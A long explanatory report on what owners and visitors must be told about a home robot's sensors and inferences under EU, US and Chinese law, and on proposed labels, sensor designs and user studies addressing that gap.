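Under California's general privacy law, personal information includes inferences a business uses to build a profile of someone, so residents can ask a business covered by the law what it has inferred about them. Omar could use this right with the manufacturer, but only if he suspected it had a profile of him.

Recording laws may help Omar more than privacy notices do. California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Federal law requires only one participant's consent. Clara's consent could therefore cover her own conversation with Omar, but not one between Omar and another guest while she is upstairs.

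If Omar sued for invasion of privacy, the manufacturer could argue that he had accepted the risk. Kaminski gives the example of a couple who embraced at a fair and couldn't claim that a published photograph of them violated their privacy. A dining room is much more private than a fair, but the manufacturer might still argue that Omar gave implied consent by staying. Kaminski also leaves open whether courts will treat a robot that lulls people into revealing too much as a deceptive technology or as the equivalent of a false friend.

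### China's rules on humanlike AI

China has rules specifically for humanlike AI. Five government agencies published the Interim Measures for humanlike interaction services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, as reported in the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

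These rules don't cover a robot just because it has a humanlike body. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, work assistants and education among the exclusions, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Clara's robot probably falls outside the rules if it only washes dishes and answers questions, but it may be covered if it also asks how she is feeling every evening.

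The interim measures, available in full in Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. Providers must remind users again, for example in a pop-up window, if they show signs of excessive dependence. They must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and prominently warn elderly users about safety risks.

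Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat histories, and generally need consent to share this data with third parties. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

None of the 32 articles expressly requires providers to explain what their systems can sense or infer, but the rules do require providers to infer some personal things about users. Providers must identify minors, respond when they discover that a user is in extreme emotional distress, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger. A user could therefore know that a companion is AI without knowing that it is checking for signs of a crisis.

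Providers disclose more to the government. Before launching a service, they must assess its safety and send the provincial internet regulator a report on matters including training data and how they detect users in crisis. According to Latham & Watkins, fines for violations not covered by other laws reach about $15,000 in serious cases, or $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service. The law firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

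China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies more widely. Companies must tell people who is handling their information, how and why, what kinds they use, and how long they will keep it. For sensitive information, such as biometric data, they must also explain why they need it and how using it affects the person. Like the GDPR, the law exempts individuals handling information for personal or family purposes.

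段 and colleagues argue that this law provides a basic framework but lacks practical guidance for robots that are always present and sensing. They warn that people near such a robot may not notice that it is collecting data. New ethics rules may put some pressure on developers, since reviewers are supposed to consider whether a developer has reasonably disclosed an algorithm's purpose, operation and risks. But passing this review doesn't mean that a dinner guest has been told anything.

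On-screen avatars may face additional identity-disclosure rules. In April 2026, the government was consulting on a draft that would require a prominent "digital human" label for as long as an avatar was on display.

### What Clara and Omar must be told

The table lists the main information Clara and Omar should receive if the robot offers companionship and its manufacturer uses the recording for its own purposes.

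| | Clara, the buyer | Omar, the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | That it is AI, unless this is obvious; what data it can generate and store; how the manufacturer uses her personal data; its main characteristics | That it is AI, if he interacts with it and this isn't obvious; how the manufacturer uses his personal data; possibly that it reads emotions |
| United States | Anything needed to stop the maker's claims or the robot's design from being misleading; in some states, that a companion isn't human | No general federal notice; in Illinois, written notice before a face scan or voiceprint; in California, a request for consent before it records a confidential conversation |
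| China | That it is AI; how the manufacturer uses her personal information | How the manufacturer uses his personal information; that it is AI, if he counts as a user |

Clara has the best chance of learning about the robot's all-round cameras if she is in the EU, where she can rely on both the Data Act and consumer law. In the United States, her position depends more on what the maker has said and how the robot behaves. No rule in any of the three jurisdictions expressly requires anyone to tell Omar that the robot can see behind itself.

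段 and colleagues consider disclosure of AI identity an emerging minimum standard in all three jurisdictions, but Omar can already see that the robot is a machine.

The legal duties around emotion reading depend heavily on who uses the robot. Suppose Clara is a dentist in the EU and moves the same robot to her reception desk. She is now a deployer, so when Omar comes in for an appointment, she must tell him that it reads his emotions. She must also give him a GDPR notice about the recording, because the household exemption no longer applies. But she can't use the robot to read her receptionist's emotions, even if she posts a notice, unless she has a medical or safety reason.

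## What rules and designs have been proposed?

No law expressly requires anyone to tell Omar that Clara's robot can see behind itself. One proposal is to make disclosure of such capabilities mandatory. Others would change the robot's design so that there is less to disclose.

### Sensor transparency

Schafer and Edwards based their version of this rule on the fourth of the Principles of Robotics from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Under that principle, designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. Schafer and Edwards would extend it to the robot's senses. They argue that designers shouldn't unnecessarily give forward-facing eyes to a robot that senses infrared in every direction, and that designers who do should find another way to show people what it can sense.

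People also need to be able to act on the information. Victorian employers lived among servants, but they knew what a butler could see and hear, and could behave accordingly. By this standard, "360° infrared sensor" is a poor disclosure if a guest reading it wouldn't realize that switching off the light won't hide them. Schafer and Edwards also want designers to choose sensors partly by how easily people can avoid them, for example by stepping out of view.

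The principle protects more than personal data. A factory worker might turn their back on a robot to smoke an unauthorised cigarette, unaware that the robot can sense heat. A robot that watches skilled workers might also learn the movements that make those workers valuable to their employer.

Schafer and Edwards claim that humanlike features mislead people, but they acknowledge that this claim needs stronger evidence, which is still lacking. The case for sensor transparency doesn't depend on it, because a guest who doesn't know about a robot's rear sensor needs the same information whether the robot's face misled them or they had never heard of LiDAR.

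#### The security objection

Openness can also make a robot easier to attack. Schafer and Edwards imagine a self-driving robot that slows down when its sensors detect people. Vandals who paint over the sensors could cause an accident. The manufacturer could prevent this by hiding the sensors, but passers-by would then find it harder to avoid being recorded.

Schafer and Edwards propose a bargain in which the robot displays its sensors, and in return people leave the sensors alone and let the robot collect the data it needs to move safely. The operator must collect as little data as possible, use it only for safety and then destroy it. If a factory robot learns to move safely by watching workers, their employer must not use what the robot has learned to replace them.

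They expect people to interfere less with a robot that treats their data fairly, but they didn't test this. Fair data handling seems more likely to deter someone worried about privacy than someone who enjoys breaking things.

The security objection is also weaker for a home robot than for one on the street, since few guests would try to disable its sensors. Hiding sensors does little to stop a determined attacker if the sensors' details are online, as they are for the G1's LiDAR. It mainly keeps the information from guests, who are unlikely to look it up. A manufacturer can also tell people that a robot detects them from behind without explaining how to disable the sensor.

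A similar dispute has arisen over security labels. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* objects that making manufacturers publish unpatched vulnerabilities could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep such flaws off a public label, but it doesn't apply to features that aren't flaws, such as a camera's field of view.

### Ratings and rules for humanlike systems

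Peter and colleagues want a test that measures how humanlike an AI system is. Companies might then have to disclose the result as a rating, and legislators could set limits for particular settings and age groups. For instance, a children's toy might have a lower limit than a customer service agent.

Parents could learn something about a talking toy from a rating like this, but not whether it has a camera. Two robots with the same face and voice could get the same rating even if only one could see in the dark. A plain box full of sensors might get the lowest rating, and buyers could take that to mean it was harmless. The rating would therefore have to appear alongside a disclosure of the product's capabilities.

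Rosenberg makes several proposals about avatars that sell things:

- Companies should clearly tell users whenever a system monitors their emotions or physical reactions.
- Virtual salespeople should look different from real ones, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor.
- Avatars shouldn't borrow features from the user's own face, which research suggests can increase trust.
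- Regulators should ban systems that detect a user's reactions and adjust their persuasion in real time.

The emotion notice would disclose a capability, but it wouldn't tell users how accurate the readings were. The ban would protect people who ignore notices, but regulators would have trouble defining it because a good tutor also watches for confusion and tries another explanation. Rosenberg accepts that some related techniques could be useful in tutors and assistants. A narrower ban could cover only systems that adapt to a user's reactions on behalf of a paying sponsor. To enforce it, regulators would need to know what the company had designed the system to achieve, and they couldn't reliably learn that by talking to the avatar.

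### Existing labels and standards

Researchers have developed privacy labels for smart home devices, and the United States is introducing an official security label. The Federal Communications Commission's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) established a voluntary programme for wireless consumer products. Qualifying products can carry the US Cyber Trust Mark and a QR code that links to a public registry.

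The programme has been slow to start. The FCC (2026) chose a new lead administrator, the ioXt Alliance, in April. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the commissioner in charge was still waiting for labelled products to reach shops. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), the latest proposals would require manufacturers to renew their certification every three years. Home security cameras, baby monitors and products for children might face more frequent checks.

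Shoppers who scan the code would learn, for example, how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set up the device safely. This information is useful, but a robot that keeps hackers out could still record people from behind without their knowledge. The FCC is also asking for comments on how to display the registry's information (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The current programme is about cybersecurity, but a similar registry could describe a robot's senses.

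*Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that coach people on their wellbeing, discusses two technical standards. IEEE 7001-2021 describes testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but doesn't appear to address psychological or emotional safety. The paper also cites a review that found a regulatory gap for robots in private homes. Even a good standard may not help a guest if manufacturers can choose whether to follow it.

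### A sample label

The table shows what a short label for an invented home robot could include, and whether an independent tester could check each part.

| Field | Sample entry | Can a tester check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Two cameras, four microphones and a LiDAR sensor. No heat sensor. | Yes, by taking the robot apart |
| Range | Detects people on all sides up to 10 metres away, even in the dark. Recognises faces only in front of it. Can't see through walls. | Yes, by trying it in a furnished room |
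| Inference | Identifies members of the household. Guesses mood from voices, often wrongly. | Partly. Tests can reveal an inference but can't rule out others. |
| Storage | Keeps video for 24 hours and a map of the home until the owner deletes it. | On the robot, yes. On the company's servers, only with access to them. |
| Remote access | The owner and company staff can use its cameras. A light comes on when they do. | Partly. A tester can check the light but can't tell who will be watching. |
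| Recipients | The manufacturer and its cloud provider. No advertisers. | Partly. Network traffic can show where data goes first, but not who gets it next. |

The entries include limits because people also expect too much of robots. Someone who reads only that this robot detects people in the dark might think it can recognise them there too.

Independent checks matter because a manufacturer's own list may be wrong. For example, researchers who examined the G1 found hardware that didn't match its specifications. Checking what hardware a robot contains is generally easier than checking what happens to its data.

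Nobody can verify a list of future inferences, because later software may draw new ones from old recordings. The label could instead include a promise, such as "We will not use recordings to infer health conditions." A tester can't confirm that the company will keep its promise, but a regulator could act if it found the company had broken it. Deleting the recordings is safer, because it prevents new inferences from them.

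An update can also give a robot new abilities, so a printed label might be wrong long before a three-year renewal. The label would need a date and a link to the current version. The robot could tell its owner about important changes before installing them.

Guests may never see the box, so a notice by the front door or on the robot could read, "This robot can detect you from every side, even in the dark. Its owner and company staff can use its cameras." This leaves out a lot, but guests would learn that stepping behind the robot won't give them privacy.

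### Making the form honest

A robot's averted eyes would be less misleading if its other camera were just as easy to see. Designers could keep the friendly face but put a bright ring around a rear camera, or leave a LiDAR unit uncovered rather than hide most of it behind a small window. Exposed sensors are easier to damage or block, however, and some buyers may find them ugly. A guest who sees a lens still can't tell the camera's range or what the software infers.

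A physical shutter is easier to understand, though it leaves the LiDAR and microphones working. A motorised shutter is convenient, but faulty or hacked software could open it. Nobody can open a purely manual shutter remotely, but while it is closed the robot may not see that its owner has fallen and needs help.

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator to make their voices sound robotic. A ring modulator multiplies a voice by a steady tone. For example, multiplying a 200-hertz component of the voice by a 30-hertz tone produces new components at 170 and 230 hertz. Mixing these with the original voice makes it sound metallic.

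Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz, with an amplitude of at least 20%. They chose this effect because films and television have used it for decades to voice robots, including the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. It also works in any language and in real time, and they argue that people could recognise it within a second. They don't expect scammers to use it, but they think most AI voices will come from large companies that could.

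The essay says its metallic voice effect leaves speech intelligible, but it gives sample clips rather than results from listening tests. Regulators would need to check whether the effect causes problems for people with hearing loss before making it compulsory. It would be most useful on the phone, where a caller can't see who is speaking. Omar wouldn't learn about the rear camera on Clara's robot from a metallic voice, which might remind him of an old film robot and lead him to underestimate the machine.

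The consumer group Public Citizen similarly wants companies to remove or minimise humanlike features. Its *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous* suggests that a chatbot could call itself "this model" instead of "I". This might discourage users from thinking of the chatbot as a person, but it doesn't tell them whether the chatbot remembers their conversations.

### Limiting the capability

A manufacturer could instead limit a robot to roughly human senses, with cameras that cover only what a person could see and no sensors that work in the dark. A guest who assumed the robot couldn't see behind itself would then be right. But the robot might back into that guest, or fail to find someone who had fallen in an unlit hall.

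Humanlike senses can be less private than superhuman ones, since an ordinary camera records details that LiDAR misses. Li and colleagues recommend that robots use low-detail sensors, such as motion sensors, for routine work and turn on their cameras only after a spoken command. The robot would still have some superhuman senses, but its data would be less revealing. Its manufacturer would have to disclose those senses, and the robot would be worse at tasks that require recognising objects.

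Local processing keeps more of the data in the home, but it doesn't stop people from feeling observed. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports on a test of a robot that reminded families about their routines. The researchers limited how often it took photographs, prioritized local processing and added privacy switches that the families could control. They also told the families when the robot would take a picture and agreed with them on where it could go. Some participants still found the robot intrusive.

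Local storage also does little to protect people from the robot's owner. A partner may find it easier to check what someone did during the day if the recordings are on a device in the kitchen. The robot's own computer may also be less powerful than the company's servers, so a manufacturer might have to choose between slower responses, fewer features and a higher price.

Collecting less data limits what robots can learn from experience. A robot that forgets everything each night, for example, can't learn a family's habits. One of Li and colleagues' participants was reluctant to let a robot keep only essential information, saying it would be sad if the robot couldn't remember small things. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), which proposes robots that behave more like animals, points out that the senses that make interaction richer can also give a robot more sensitive information.

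### What users ask for

In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people in the United States who owned smart home devices and had used AI chatbots. The researchers combined the features of five home robots sold on Amazon into one imaginary product, which participants believed was real until after the interviews. The interviewers didn't use the word "privacy" until the last part of the interview.

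About half wanted to know what the robot could collect and learn about them. Most wanted privacy and security information on the packaging or online, while a few wanted the robot itself to provide it. Some wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was collecting data, and a few wanted to cover or unplug its sensors. One woman asked for "a kill switch".

Another participant said she "wouldn't even know where to begin" with concerns about something so new. This is a problem for regulators who base a label on what users request, because people can't ask about a robot sense they've never heard of. Experts in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* demanded more broadly that users be fully informed about what a robot can do and what data it shares.

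Bell and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of robots that infer emotions show when a robot is doing this, let users review and delete the results, and let them turn the feature off. The researchers based these recommendations on participants' wider expectations about data, since they didn't test a feature of this kind in the interviews.

Only a few of Bell and colleagues' participants worried about a robot moving around and mapping their homes, but everyone in Li and colleagues' study of 15 households worried about a robot's mobility. The methods may explain the difference. Li's participants watched a real robot move around a room, marked where it could go on plans of their own homes and discussed situations chosen to raise privacy problems. People may not realise how a robot's mobility affects their privacy until they see one move.

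Besides lens covers and off switches, the households wanted to choose which rooms the robot entered and when, keep each person's information separate, and review or delete recordings. Many preferred to store data locally. Some wanted notices to be discreet symbols, while others preferred interruptions they couldn't miss.

Several participants didn't want the work that came with this control. One complained about having to tell a robot "over and over again" not to collect something. Some suggested that the robot could recognise private moments by itself, such as when someone whispered in another person's ear. People would then have less to manage, but the robot would have to watch and interpret the whisper, so it would make more inferences about them.

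A humanlike face might make people more alert to a robot's listening but less willing to use the switch. One woman liked the robot's face because it reminded her that the robot was listening, while another participant expected to "feel bad turning it off". These were reactions to a single laboratory session, and the participants were mostly white and well educated. They may behave differently after living with a robot for a year.

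### Who is protected and who can check?

The table compares the main options for a home robot.

| Option | Protection for the owner | Protection for a bystander | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability label | Helps them choose a robot | Only if they see a notice | Testers for hardware, auditors for stored data |
| Human-likeness rating | Shows how humanlike it is | Little | Testers, once a reliable test exists |
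| Ban on adaptive persuasion | Limits manipulation | The same, if it covers everyone the robot talks to | Regulators with access to the company's systems |
| Visible sensors | Show where the sensors are | The same, if they recognise them | Anyone who can see the robot, for the sensors on display |
| Physical shutter | Blocks one sensor | The same, if it is closed | Anyone in the room |
| Robotic voice | Helps on the phone | Little, since they can see it's a robot | Anyone who can hear it |
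| Fewer or weaker sensors | Limits what it can record | The same, without having to do anything | Testers |
| Local processing | Keeps data from the manufacturer | The same, but not from the owner | Testers who monitor network traffic, in part |

Labels help buyers more than bystanders. A buyer can compare products for weeks, while a guest might notice the label only after saying something private. Using fewer sensors protects everyone in the room, including a baby or someone with dementia who couldn't understand a notice, but everyone loses the safety those sensors could provide. A shutter lets people choose for each situation, but the owner may decide who can close it. In one of the 15 households, a mother considered sending a robot to check on her children, and her daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off.

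Enforcement depends on what regulators can inspect. They can buy a robot and measure the range of its sensors without the manufacturer's help. To check what data it stores, who receives that data or how it tries to persuade users, they need access to company records and software, perhaps through regular audits.

A company that benefits from hiding a capability can choose not to apply for a voluntary label. If a label were mandatory, regulators could keep robots without one off the market. The FCC already has a similar power on national security grounds. Law360's *Humanoids, Other Robotics Added To FCC's Nat'l Security List* reports that the FCC added newly produced foreign humanoids to a list of products that face import and marketing restrictions in the United States. That decision doesn't require American manufacturers to disclose what their own robots can see.
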